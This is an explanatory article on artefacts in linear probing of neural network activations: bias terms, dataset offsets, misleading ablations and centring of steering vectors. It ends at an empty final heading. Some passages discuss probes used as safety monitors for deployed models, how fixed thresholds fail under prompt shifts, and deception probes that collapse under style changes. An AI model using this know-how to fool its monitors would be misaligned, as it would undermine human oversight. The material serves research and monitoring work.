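# Artefacts in linear probing: bias terms, offsets and misleading ablations

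## What a linear probe measures and where constants enter

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a neural network's internal activations to find out what information the network holds about its input. For example, to test whether a language model distinguishes true statements from false ones, researchers can run a few hundred of each through the model, record its activations, and fit a flat boundary that separates the two groups. If the boundary also separates new statements correctly, researchers usually conclude that the model represents truth.

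That conclusion can be wrong because of constants in the data and the classifier. The recorded activations contain quantities shared by all inputs, or by all inputs from one dataset, and the classifier adds its own constant. These constants can shift a probe's scores and change its direction. They can also make the follow-up experiment misleading, in which researchers delete the direction and check whether the model gets worse.

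### From an activation to a score

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it holds a list of numbers for each token, often several thousand of them. This list is the activation, h. A linear probe turns it into a single score:

score = w·h + b

The list w holds one weight for each number in h, and w·h is the sum of those numbers, each multiplied by its weight. The probe labels an input positive when the score is above zero, so the intercept b, a single number, sets the decision threshold. Dividing w by its length gives the probe direction, u = w/‖w‖, and u·h measures how far the activation extends along it. The probe does not change the network. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, used the same formula with one score per class, and compared their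 probes to thermometers that take readings at many places without affecting what they measure.

To train a probe, researchers collect activations with known labels and choose w and b to fit them. Bajwa and Poesio (2026) compare two common methods in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*. Logistic regression converts the score into a probability (a score of zero becomes 0.5) and searches for the w and b that make the true labels most probable. The difference-in-means method calculates w directly by subtracting the mean activation of the negative class from that of the positive class. It still needs a threshold, which researchers can place midway between the two class means.

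A probe's score on examples outside its training set is the one that matters. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) trained their probes on 80% of a set of medical facts and tested them on the rest. They kept the correct and incorrect versions of each fact on the same side of the split, so that no test fact appeared in the training data.

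### Ranking and threshold

Accuracy is the share of inputs whose scores fall on the correct side of the threshold. AUROC is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for a perfect ranking. Adding the same number to every score does not change the ranking, so a misplaced threshold does not affect AUROC.

For example, suppose each activation has two numbers. Let w = (1, 0), so that the probe uses only the first number, and let b = −10.

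| Class | Activation h | Score with b = −10 | Score with b = 0 | Score with b = −10, after a new template adds 5 to the first number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive | (11, 4) | 1 | 11 | 6 |
| positive | (12, 6) | 2 | 12 | 7 |
| positive | (13, 5) | 3 | 13 | 8 |
| negative | (9, 5) | −1 | 9 | 4 |
| negative | (8, 4) | −2 | 8 | 3 |
| negative | (7, 6) | −3 | 7 | 2 |
| **Accuracy** | | 100% | 50% | 50% |
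| **AUROC** | | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With the right intercept, the probe classifies every example correctly. Removing the intercept, or keeping it but changing the prompt template, makes every score positive and reduces accuracy to chance, although every positive example still scores higher than every negative one.

A real probe's best cut-off can shift with wording even when the underlying facts stay the same. Mishra and colleagues had a language model rewrite 500 US medical exam questions in four styles: textbook prose, patient language, clinical shorthand and colloquial English. They trained probes on the textbook versions, then found the cut-off that best separated correct from incorrect statements in each style. For Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, the best cut-offs on the probability scale were 0.64 for textbook, 0.97 for patient, 1.00 for clinical and 0.04 for colloquial wording. On the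 scale of w·h + b, the patient and colloquial cut-offs are roughly +3.5 and −3.2.

This result only partly matches the toy example, because the ranking also got worse. AUROC fell from 0.808 on textbook wording to between 0.681 and 0.730 on the other styles, and moving to the best threshold raised accuracy by at most 5.5 percentage points. The best thresholds are also probably noisy, since Mishra and colleagues chose and scored each one on the same 200 test statements.

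The clearest threshold failure in their results occurs with a smaller model, Gemma-2-2B, on colloquial wording. The reported scores imply that the probe marked only 29 of 200 statements as correct, when 100 were. A better cut-off would have raised accuracy from 55.5% to 64.5%.

Thresholds also do not carry over between methods of fitting a probe. Bajwa and Poesio report AUROC partly because the scores of their logistic-regression probes centre on zero, while raw difference-in-means projections do not. A probe intended for deployment still needs a threshold, and setting it requires separate data. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), on detecting errors from activations, selects a layer by AUROC and then sets the threshold separately, using scores for examples that the probe scoring them had not seen in training.

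### Three constants

The toy activations sit around (10, 5), and only the departures from that point distinguish one input from another. Any activation splits in the same way:

h = m + d

where m is the common mean, the average activation over a broad set of inputs, and d is whatever is particular to this input. The probe's score then becomes

score = w·m + w·d + b

Only the middle term, w·d, varies. In the toy case w·m is 10 and b is −10, so they cancel and the score is w·d. The constants w·m and b affect the probe's output only through their sum, so nobody can tell from the scores how much of the constant came from the network and how much from the probe.

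The common mean is the constant that all inputs share. There is no reason to expect it to be zero, because networks add fixed parameters to every activation and some activations barely vary with the text. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) reports evidence of a substantial common mean in both a small language model and a vision model. Later layers have adapted to it. A constant that the network relies on serves as a bias term, whether it is a stored parameter or an activation that barely varies.

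An offset is a constant that only some inputs share: those from one dataset, one prompt template or one format. Writing s for the offset and r for what remains, d = s + r and

score = w·m + w·s + w·r + b

In the last column of the table, s is (5, 0). Within one template, the offset behaves like the common mean and cannot affect the ranking. When two templates are pooled, the offset differs between examples, and a probe can fit the offset rather than the concept if the labels correlate with the templates. Whether something counts as a constant therefore depends on which inputs are averaged.

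The probe's intercept b is part of the classifier, not the network. Changing it shifts the probe's score on every input but doesn't affect the model's behaviour. It is therefore the least harmful of the constants for a claim about representation, though it may be the most troublesome for a monitor with a fixed threshold.

### Zero ablation and mean ablation

A probe does not change the network, so researchers who want to know whether a direction u affects the model's output have to intervene. They ablate the direction by giving the activation the same value along u for every input, then let the network finish its computation and measure how much worse it performs. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) stated early that removing a direction's influence requires stopping its value from depending on the input, and that the choice of fixed value can greatly affect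 the result.

Zero ablation sets the component along u to zero:

h_zero = h − (u·h)u

Mean ablation sets it to its average:

h_mean = h − (u·h)u + (u·m)u

Substituting h = m + d into the formula for mean ablation gives h − (u·d)u. Mean ablation therefore removes the variation along u but keeps the mean's component along u, while zero ablation removes both. The two results differ by (u·m)u, which is the same vector for every input.

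In the toy case, zero ablation turns (11, 4) into (0, 4) and mean ablation turns it into (10, 4). Either ablation makes the probe useless, because all six inputs then receive the same score, −10 after zero ablation and 0 after mean ablation. The two cases are very different for the rest of the network, which normally receives first numbers between 7 and 13, so 10 is an ordinary value and 0 is one it has never received.

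The same definitions exist for whole components, such as an attention head (a part of a layer that moves information between tokens). *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that zero is an arbitrary value, with no reason to be neutral for the model. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) describes how zeroing a component irrelevant to the task could still cause damage, because it may push later components outside their usual range, and some of those may well be relevant. A drop in performance would then come from the missing constant, even if the model never used the information the probe found.

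Mean ablation requires choosing the inputs over which to take the mean. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that the method deletes information that varies across the chosen distribution and preserves what is constant across it. If all the reference inputs share one template, the mean includes that template's offset, and the offset survives the ablation.

### Information that is readable and information the network uses

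Alain and Bengio described probing as a way to ask whether part of a model contains any information about some factor. They trained probes at successive depths of ResNet-50, an image classifier, and found that the error in predicting the image's class fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last layer they probed. They also probed a small digit-recognition network before any training, and its random layers alone reduced the error from 8% to 2%. The probes could therefore identify the digit easily even though the network had not yet learned to use that information.

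Another of their experiments instead drew a conclusion from poor readability. They successfully trained a 128-layer network with a shortcut around the first half, and used probes to show that no useful signal passed through the skipped half. Poor readability can therefore reveal that part of a network is idle, though good readability is weaker evidence that a part is in use.

Belinkov's (2021) review, *Probing Classifiers*, centres on this gap. Researchers train the probe after the network and on a different task, and the probe's score measures performance only on that second task. The score therefore shows a correlation between activations and a property, but not whether the property plays any part in the network's predictions. In work Belinkov cites, which he did with Ravichander and Hovy, every training example had the same value of some linguistic property, so the property was useless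 for the network's task. Probes could still learn to predict it. The intervention studies he reviews had mixed results. In one, adjusting activations with a probe's help improved a language model's grammatical agreement, while in another, removing properties that probes predicted well did not necessarily reduce performance much.

In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) could identify the speaker from a speech model's activations with 94.5% balanced accuracy, and the speech sound with 70.3%. They argue that this does not mean the speaker is more important to the model, because the figures measure how available each kind of information is and cannot be used to compare how much each contributes. They also warn that a probe for grammatical category may succeed by detecting which word is present, since many words almost always occur in one category. Similarly, a probe for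 a concept can succeed by detecting a template's offset.

### Probes as evidence and as monitors

These errors matter because researchers use probe results to support claims about what models represent, and other work builds on those claims. If a "truth direction" largely reflects the format of a question, later experiments that add or delete it will measure the effects of changing the model's representation of format.

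Probes are also used for safety monitoring, largely because the model has already computed the activations and scoring them takes little more than a multiplication. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) acknowledges work at Google that added probes to production deployments of its Gemini models. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as "Layer 0" of the company's internal monitoring. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions*, OpenAI designed these probes to catch as many risks as possible, even if that means some false alarms, and it sends a random 5% of unflagged activity for further review. A model-based reviewer, rather than the probes, checks OpenAI's frontier reinforcement-learning runs and internal traffic from Codex, its coding agent.

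Every constant in the formula affects a monitor with a fixed threshold. If a new system prompt shifts all the scores up, reviewers get far too many alarms, and if it shifts them down, they get few or none. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) found that its probes consistently rated conversations as less serious than a GPT-4o judge did. A misplaced intercept would produce this kind of one-sided error, but so could a poorly learned concept, which the paper suggests is the cause on its mental-health dataset.

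A researcher can correct a probe's intercept by refitting one number on labelled examples from the new setting, but correcting a bad direction requires new training data. The deception probes in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) reached an AUROC of at least 0.998 on clean data but collapsed when the style of the text changed. If all the test examples share the new style, a uniform shift in scores cannot explain the fall in AUROC, so a new threshold would not have fixed these probes. Training on varied styles did fix them, with a mean AUROC of 0.979 to 0.983 even on styles absent from training.

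## How a constant gets into a probe's direction

A shift that all inputs share usually doesn't affect a probe's direction, because the intercept can absorb it. A constant does change the direction when the probe lacks a free intercept, when researchers compute the direction from one class alone, or when the shift differs between the classes. Logistic regression can also give a misleading direction without a constant, because it adjusts its weights to cancel noise.

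### Why a shift common to all inputs is harmless

Suppose every activation moves by the same vector c, so that h becomes h + c. Keeping the weights w and changing the intercept from b to b − w·c gives

w·(h + c) + (b − w·c) = w·h + b

so every input keeps its old score. The loss that training minimises depends only on the scores and the labels, usually with an added penalty on the size of w to discourage overfitting. The shift changes neither the achievable scores nor the penalty, so the best w stays the same and only b moves.

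Adding a constant vector c to every activation doesn't change the difference-in-means direction, because (μ₊ + c) − (μ₋ + c) = μ₊ − μ₋, where μ₊ and μ₋ are the mean activations of the two classes.

This argument holds only at the optimum, and only if the intercept can take any value without penalty and the shift c is the same for every input. An optimiser that stops early may not reach the optimum, and a large common mean slows convergence, so it is still sensible to subtract the mean before training.

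### A missing or penalised intercept

Suppose activations have two coordinates. Coordinate 1 is 10 for every input, so it carries no information. Coordinate 2 is 1 for negatives and 3 for positives.

A maximum-margin probe has the smallest weights that give every positive a score of at least 1 and every negative a score of at most −1. Marks and Tegmark (2023) point out in *The Geometry of Truth* that logistic regression converges to this direction when a flat boundary can separate the classes. This usually happens with a few hundred examples and several thousand coordinates, provided the penalty is weak.

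With a free intercept, the solution is w = (0, 1) and b = −2. Without one, the weights must satisfy

10w₁ + 3w₂ ≥ 1 and 10w₁ + w₂ ≤ −1

Subtracting the second condition from the first gives w₂ ≥ 1. At w₂ = 1, both conditions hold only if w₁ = −0.2, and any larger w₂ needs a more negative w₁. The solution is therefore w = (−0.2, 1). The product −0.2 × 10 = −2 replaces the missing intercept. This probe classifies every example correctly, but its direction lies partly along a coordinate that contains no information about the label.

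Including an intercept does not help much if the penalty applies to it too. Some software treats the intercept as the weight on an extra coordinate fixed at 1 and penalises it like any other weight. The fit then minimises the penalty subject to 10w₁ + b = −2. Because a unit of w₁ shifts the score ten times as far as a unit of b, the solution is w₁ ≈ −0.198 and b ≈ −0.02, and coordinate 1 supplies 99% of the shift.

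A strong penalty combined with unequal classes can distort the direction far more. As the penalty grows, the direction of logistic regression without an intercept approaches pμ₊ − (1 − p)μ₋, where p is the share of positives. With equal classes, this is the direction of the difference in means. With 60% positives, it is 0.6 × (10, 3) − 0.4 × (10, 1) = (2, 1.4), which lies closer to the uninformative first coordinate than to the informative second one. Putting weight on the constant lowers the loss because it shifts predictions towards the more common class. With a free intercept, the same strong penalty gives the difference in means whatever the class sizes.

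| How the probe is fitted | w | b | Angle from coordinate 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin, free intercept | (0, 1) | −2 | 0° |
| Maximum margin, penalised intercept | (−0.198, 1) | −0.02 | 11° |
| Maximum margin, no intercept | (−0.2, 1) | none | 11° |
| Logistic regression, very strong penalty, no intercept, 60% positives | proportional to (2, 1.4) | none | 55° |

The 11° tilt does not depend on the size of the common mean as such. Write Δ for μ₊ − μ₋ and q for the midpoint between the class means. If each class is a single point and q lies further from zero than from either class, the maximum-margin direction without an intercept is

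w ∝ Δ − (Δ·q / q·q) q

This is the class difference with its component along the midpoint removed, so the tilt depends on the angle between Δ and q. If coordinate 1 were 1 instead of 10, the midpoint would be (1, 2), which is much closer in direction to Δ. Then w would be (−2, 1), a tilt of 63°. If the class difference is perpendicular to the midpoint, the probe needs no intercept.

Even the 11° tilt is enough to spoil an ablation. Zero ablation along (−0.2, 1) turns the positive example (10, 3) into about (10.19, 2.04) and the negative example (10, 1) into about (9.81, 1.96). The classes still differ, now mostly along coordinate 1, which used to be constant, so a new probe with an intercept would classify the examples perfectly. Mean ablation gives the same result when the classes are equal in size, because this direction is perpendicular to their common mean. If a model still worked after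 such an ablation, the reason could be that the label information was still there.

Subtracting the mean before training solves the problem in this example. The examples become (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the maximum-margin direction becomes (0, 1). If the classes differ in size, the overall mean is not midway between them, which misplaces the threshold but doesn't change the direction here. Marks and Tegmark always centre their data and fit probes without an intercept, because they need a direction but not a threshold. Bajwa and Poesio centre each coordinate and scale it to unit variance before logistic regression. They apply the training set's means and variances to new examples, so a new dataset can still have its own offset.

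Leaving out the intercept also makes the size of a score hard to interpret. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, define a probe's score as w·h alone. On Gemma-2-2B, their average toxicity score fell by 60%, from 102.52 to 41.28, when they removed the parts of the computation that fed the probe but not the model's next word. The model did not necessarily lose 60% of its information about toxicity, because an unknown part of the original 102.52 is the constant w·m. The score on non-toxic prompts would give a usable zero point.

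### The mean of one class

Sometimes researchers have only positive examples, such as a collection of fantasy stories, and take the mean activation as the direction for the concept. In the two-coordinate example, the positive mean is (10, 3), which lies 73° away from the informative coordinate. The negative mean is (10, 1), so two classes that are opposites by construction get almost the same "concept direction", with a cosine similarity of 0.98 (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones).

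Used as a probe, (10, 3) still ranks the examples correctly, with a score of 109 for positives and 103 for negatives. This depends on coordinate 1 being constant. If it varied by one unit for some unrelated reason, the score would change by 10, which is more than the gap of 6 between the classes.

Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, describe the problem in general form. They wrote each activation from a target dataset as

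hᵢ = αᵢf + m + vᵢ

where f is the direction of the concept, αᵢ is its strength in example i, m is the common mean and vᵢ is whatever else is particular to that example. If the vᵢ average out to zero over many examples, the dataset's mean approaches αf + m, where α is the average strength. Subtracting the mean activation over a broad sample of the model's training text, which approximates m, leaves αf.

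They tested this on fantasy, science fiction and sports stories in GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019, by listing the vocabulary items most aligned with each direction. Without centring, the top five were the same for all three genres: "unthinkable", "enormous", "massive", "immense" and "fateful". With centring, the fantasy list included "enchanted" and "magical", the science fiction list "interstellar" and "humanity", and the sports list "victorious" and "cheering". Something the three datasets shared evidently dominated the uncentred directions.

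Centring also improved steering, which means adding a direction to a model's activations as it runs to change its output. Jorgensen and colleagues averaged activations from prompts that demonstrated a task, such as naming a country's capital, and added the result to GPT-J-6B's activations as it processed a new prompt with no demonstrations. At layer 15, average accuracy over six tasks was 29.2% with the raw mean and 45.7% with the centred one. Most of the gain came from two tasks, capitals and English-to-French translation. Centring did not help at every layer, and the distance of a layer's activations from zero did not seem to predict where it would help. The common mean therefore explains the identical word lists well but does not fully account for the steering results.

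The derivation also depends on the vᵢ averaging out, and they may not. Fantasy stories are all narrative prose, so whatever distinguishes narrative prose from the model's general training text remains after the subtraction and becomes part of the "fantasy" direction. Subtracting the mean of stories in other genres instead would remove it. Taking the difference in means between two well-matched classes does this automatically, which is probably why Jorgensen and colleagues suspect that methods built on contrasting prompts implicitly centre their directions.

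### An offset that coincides with the label

A difference in means cancels only what the two classes share. Suppose all the positives come from one prompt template, with offset s₊, and all the negatives from another, with offset s₋. Writing r₊ and r₋ for the class means of what remains, the difference is

μ₊ − μ₋ = (r₊ − r₋) + (s₊ − s₋)

Removing the common mean leaves the difference between the templates. An intercept cannot remove this difference, because b adds the same number to every score and the correction has to differ between the two classes.

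In the two-coordinate example, let the positives' template add 4 to coordinate 1, so that the positives are (14, 3) and the negatives (10, 1). The maximum-margin probe with a free intercept has w = (0.4, 0.2) and b = −5.2, so it gives twice as much weight to the template as to the concept. It classifies this data perfectly. If the two classes then swap templates, the positives become (10, 3) and score −0.6, while the negatives become (14, 1) and score 0.6. Every example is misclassified, and AUROC falls from 1 to 0.

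Centring the two templates separately does not work either. Each template contains only one class, so subtracting its mean removes the concept along with the offset, and both classes end up at (0, 0). To distinguish the label from the template, researchers need examples of both classes in each template. The experiments that vary templates while holding content fixed use this idea.

Bajwa and Poesio's training data for deception shows how hard the problem is to avoid. They paired each of 306 true facts with two system prompts (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation), one describing the assistant as honest and the other as deceptive. The assistant's words were identical in both versions and stopped five words before the end of the statement, so that either a true or a false ending could follow. They trained only on the activations for the assistant's words, because the system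 prompt contains the label.

This design cancels the topic, the wording and the template, but not the effect of the system prompt on later activations, which coincides perfectly with the label. The direction may capture an intention to deceive, or it may only record that the word "deceptive" appeared earlier, and it is impossible to tell which from the training pairs. One of the test sets separates these possibilities by casting the model as a character with a reason to lie, keeping the scenario and the question the same, and varying only whether the answer is honest. A probe that had learned only an offset from the system prompt would score at chance on it.

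Their sycophancy data only partly separates sycophancy from agreement. In a sycophantic example, the assistant agrees with a user's false claim. To stop the probe from just detecting agreement, the dataset includes honest agreements with true claims, which make up 29% of the negatives. A probe that detected only agreement would score sycophantic examples above the other 71% of negatives and the same as the honest agreements, giving an AUROC of about 0.86. A high AUROC on this data is therefore weak evidence that a probe detects sycophancy.

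The shift can also come from how probable the text is. In Marks and Tegmark's statements about which country a city is in, truth correlates at 0.85 with the log-probability that Llama-2-70B assigns to the text, so a "truth" probe could be detecting predictable text. To check, they trained probes on non-factual text that ended in either a likely or an unlikely word. These probes were accurate on statements about Spanish vocabulary, where truth and probability correlate at 0.95, and did worse than chance on some datasets where the correlation is negative. When the city statements are negated with "not", the correlation becomes −0.63, so training on both versions largely cancels the contribution of text probability. Doing so improved accuracy on other datasets, mainly on negated statements.

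### Logistic regression tilts to cancel noise

A direction can point along uninformative coordinates even when the data has no offset and the intercept is free. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives a very simple example. One sensor picks up a signal of interest plus interference from the heartbeat, and another picks up only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second reading from the first recovers the signal exactly, so the best weights are (1, −1), which put half of the total weight on a sensor that does not contain the signal.

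Marks and Tegmark illustrate the same effect with a hypothetical language model that represents truth and an unrelated feature along two directions that are not perpendicular. The feature varies independently of truth, but a change in it also changes a statement's component along the truth direction, which blurs the boundary between true and false statements. Logistic regression reduces the blur by turning its weights away from the unrelated feature, so it no longer points along the truth direction. The difference in means still points along the truth direction, because the feature has the same average in both classes and cancels.

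The size of the tilt follows from the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each coordinate varies within a class and how the coordinates vary together. If both classes are Gaussian (bell-shaped in every direction) with the same Σ, the logarithm of the odds that an example is positive is

Δᵀ Σ⁻¹ h + constant

The constant depends on the class means and class sizes, and a free intercept absorbs it. With unlimited data, logistic regression therefore finds w ∝ Σ⁻¹Δ, and no other direction gives a higher AUROC. This direction matches the difference-in-means direction only in special cases, the simplest of which is when the coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

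Haufe and colleagues worked through a case with class means (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so that Δ = (3, 0) and only coordinate 1 differs between the classes. Coordinate 1 has a within-class variance of 1.02, coordinate 2 has 0.15, and their covariance is −0.30. Then

Σ⁻¹Δ = (0.45, 0.90) / 0.063 ∝ (1, 2)

The best probe gives coordinate 2 twice as much weight as the informative coordinate, even though coordinate 2 alone has a correlation of only 0.04 with the label. Adding twice coordinate 2 to the score leaves the gap between the class means at 3 but reduces the within-class variance from 1.02 to 0.42, which raises the score's correlation with the label from 0.83 to 0.92.

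The scale of a coordinate also affects its weight. If a coordinate's values become a thousand times larger, an unpenalised probe needs only a thousandth of the weight to get the same score. In a simulation with concept directions for neural networks, *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) enlarged the coordinate that carried the concept, and the logistic-regression direction turned away from that coordinate. A small weight on a coordinate is therefore not evidence that the concept is absent there.

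This noise cancellation can increase an offset's share of the probe's direction. A template offset that coincides with the label is the same for every example in a class, so it adds nothing to the within-class variance, and Σ⁻¹ gives extra weight to directions with little variance. Suppose the template creates a gap of 1 along a coordinate with variance 0.01, and the concept creates a gap of 2 along a separate coordinate with variance 1. The difference in means is (1, 2), which includes the offset but is mostly the concept. The logistic-regression direction classifies better, but it is (1/0.01, 2/1) = (100, 2), which is almost entirely the template.

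### Filters and patterns

Haufe and colleagues distinguish a filter, the set of weights that best extracts a signal from the data, from a pattern, which describes how the data changes when the signal changes. In the heartbeat example, the filter is (1, −1) and the pattern is (1, 0), because a stronger signal raises the first sensor's reading and doesn't affect the second. A trained probe's w is a filter, but claims about where or how a network represents a concept require a pattern.

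They also give a formula for converting one into the other. For a single probe it is

a = Σₕw / (wᵀΣₕw)

where Σₕ is the covariance of all the activations, with both classes together. The numerator is the covariance of each coordinate with the probe's score, and the denominator is the variance of the score. In the two-dimensional case above, the filter (1, 2) converts to a pattern proportional to (1, 0), which correctly picks out coordinate 1.

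For a probe of the form Σ⁻¹Δ, the pattern is always proportional to Δ. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) derives this result for language-model activations. Converting an ideal logistic-regression probe to its pattern therefore recovers the direction of the difference in means, including any template offset. The conversion removes the tilt caused by noise, but it cannot separate a concept from a format that always accompanies it.

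The formula assumes data with zero mean. Code that averages the products of the coordinates without first subtracting the mean m computes Σₕ + mmᵀ instead of Σₕ. The pattern then gains an extra term (w·m)m, which points along the common mean and reintroduces a constant that the probe had correctly excluded.

### Detecting a concept and steering with its direction

If a filter and a pattern are different, the best direction for detecting a concept should often be a poor one for changing the model's behaviour. Marks and Tegmark tested this with probes for truth. They asked Llama-2 models whether statements about Spanish vocabulary were true or false, while adding the probe direction to the activations of false statements or subtracting it from those of true ones. They scaled each direction so that adding it once moved its probe's output from the value for the average false statement to the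 value for the average true one. An effect of 0 means the model's verdicts did not change. An effect of 1 means the model labelled false statements true as confidently as it normally does true ones, or labelled true statements false as confidently as it normally does false ones.

| Training statements | Model | False to true: logistic regression | False to true: difference in means | True to false: logistic regression | True to false: difference in means |
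|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 13B | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.19 | 0.90 |
| Cities | 70B | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Cities and their negations | 13B | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.97 |
| Cities and their negations | 70B | 0.61 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 13B | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.08 | 0.54 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 70B | 0.18 | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.27 |

In the 13B model, the difference in means steered much better, although the probes classified the vocabulary statements about equally well. In the 70B model the advantage was smaller, and logistic regression did better at turning true statements false in all three of these cases. The last two rows also show why a steering effect should not be treated as proof of what a direction means. Those directions came from non-factual text and distinguish likely from unlikely endings, yet the difference in means greatly shifted the models'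 true/false judgements. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the strong correlation between truth and probability in the vocabulary statements may explain this.

Comparing two fixed directions leaves open what happens between them. Sadeghi and Becker built a continuous range:

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δ

I is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A small λ keeps the full correction for noise, and a very large λ gives the difference in means. Σ has no inverse when there are fewer examples than coordinates, and the added term fixes this. They tested truthfulness and sentiment in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. Pushing harder along any direction changes the output more, so they compared steering effects at the strength that changed the model's predictions on neutral sentences by a fixed amount.

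Detection worked best when λ was close to the average within-class variance per coordinate, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the plain difference in means. Steering worked best with a direction closer to the difference in means. This held in all six combinations of model and concept, and in 59 of 60 cases when the comparison was repeated across layers. For truthfulness, the best detector steered only 21% to 64% as strongly as the difference in means.

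The results for sentiment were less clear. The best detectors steered about as well as the difference in means, and directions between the two steered 27% to 56% better. That gain shrank or disappeared when the texts used to find the direction matched those used for steering, so a mismatch between datasets probably caused much of it. Gemma's difference in means also contained a large component that neither detected the concept nor steered the model. A difference in means can evidently include components unrelated to the concept, perhaps because a coordinate that varies a lot will differ somewhat by chance between two finite samples.

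Which estimator is better for detection and which for steering can depend on the concept. Bajwa and Poesio found that logistic regression was better at detection and difference in means at steering for deception and high-stakes situations in Llama-3.1-8B. The pattern reversed for sycophancy, which they attribute partly to the data.

Palit and colleagues looked for the same split inside the model's computation. They traced which small components fed a probe for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning or truthfulness, and which fed the model's next word. Removing the components that fed only the next word changed that word in 92% to 100% of cases and barely moved the probe's score. Removing those that fed only the toxicity probe lowered its score and never changed the next word, but removing those that fed only the truthfulness probe in Gemma-2-2B changed the next word in 25% of cases. Some of this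 separation comes from the study's design, since both groups exclude any component that fed both the probe and the next word.

Steering with a difference in means is unreliable, and *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) looks for the cause in the training pairs. Steering worked better when the differences between positive and negative examples pointed the same way from pair to pair, and when the two classes overlapped little along the resulting line. Both measures help check whether the mean summarises the pairs well, but neither can rule out an offset that coincides with the label. A fixed shift between two templates adds the same vector to every pair's difference, which makes the differences more consistent and the classes easier to separate. A direction contaminated by such a shift could therefore look better on both measures than a clean one.

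## Constants measured in real activations

In the two-coordinate example, the constant coordinate was far larger than the difference between the classes. Real activations are also offset from zero, though less extremely, and the offset differs between datasets.

### The common mean and cosine similarity

Researchers knew about the common mean before large language models existed. Jorgensen and colleagues trace it to word vectors such as word2vec, which give each word one fixed list of numbers. In 2018, Mu and Viswanath found that these vectors worked better in later tasks after a correction whose first step was to subtract their mean. In 2021, Cai and colleagues found a non-zero mean throughout the layers of GPT-2 Small and BERT, two early language models, and Jorgensen and colleagues found one in a range of newer open models. This is usually called anisotropy, meaning that activations lie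 to one side of zero instead of spreading evenly around it.

A common mean makes unrelated activations look similar. Take two activations m + d₁ and m + d₂, and suppose that d₁ and d₂ both have length D and are perpendicular to each other and to m. The two inputs then have nothing in common except the constant, but their cosine similarity is

‖m‖² / (‖m‖² + D²)

which is positive, and close to 1 if the mean is long.

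*Ablating Archetypes* measured the effect in Pythia-160m, a small language model, by clustering activations from layer 6 and comparing the clusters' average activations. Subtracting the common mean reduced the mean cosine between these cluster centres from 0.362 to 0.002. In DinoV2, an image model, it reduced the mean cosine from 0.298 to −0.001. By the formula above, a cosine of 0.362 requires a common mean only about three-quarters as long as the typical distance from that mean to a cluster centre, so a moderate mean is enough to make unrelated clusters look related.

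*Ablating Archetypes* studied a method for extracting features from activations. Researchers judge such methods partly by the cosine similarity between the features found in two training runs. Features that stay close to an uncentred mean score well on this test whatever they represent. Concept directions computed from one class alone have the same problem, as shown by the cosine similarity of 0.98 between the directions for two opposite classes.

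A difference-in-means direction doesn't contain m, but its cosines can still be misleading. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, compared such directions between related models. In one model family, the raw cosine ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on which prompts were used, because a few coordinates with very large values (massive activations) dominated it. Tsatsos therefore divided each coordinate by its standard deviation before measuring angles.

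It isn't settled why networks have a common mean. The post *Understanding Counterbalanced Subtractions for Better Activation Additions* (ojorgensen, 2023) reports that the average cosine between activations in GPT-2 XL starts low and rises sharply after the first layer, so the later computation must create much of the mean. ojorgensen guesses that the mean helps the network record how strongly a feature is present. GPT-2 rescales activations to a standard length before each layer uses them, which would make a weak feature (0, 0.5) and a strong one (0, 5) identical. With a constant of 10 on the first coordinate, they become (10, 0.5) and (10, 5), and after rescaling their second coordinates are 0.05 and 0.45. If the guess is right, the network relies on the common mean as a bias term.

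### Centring a steering vector

A constant in a steering vector can do more harm than a constant in a probe's score, because steering adds the vector to the network's activations. The raw mean of a set of examples is αf + m, where m is the constant, and the activation being steered already contains m. The sum therefore contains 2m, and after rescaling, the extra m makes every other component smaller.

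This fits the large gain from centring that Jorgensen and colleagues found at layer 15 of GPT-J-6B, but it doesn't explain why centring failed to help at some other layers. They also tested centring by giving GPT-2 Small the first half of a toxic comment and letting it write the rest. They made a steering vector from affectionate text and tuned each method to minimise toxicity. The centred vector gave the least toxic and most positive continuations, outperforming both its uncentred version and a vector made by subtracting the activation for "Hate" from the activation for "Love". A centred vector made from ordinary non-toxic comments also reduced toxicity, but didn't make the text much more positive.

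The choice of mean also matters, because activations on stories have their own offset. In an earlier version of the genre experiment, ojorgensen subtracted the general mean from the average activation for sports stories. The vocabulary items most aligned with the result included "swirling", "clenched" and "pounding", which would suit almost any dramatic story. When ojorgensen instead subtracted the mean for stories of mixed genres, the list included "applause", "spectators", "scoreboard" and "Wembley".

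### A direction that transfers and a threshold that does not

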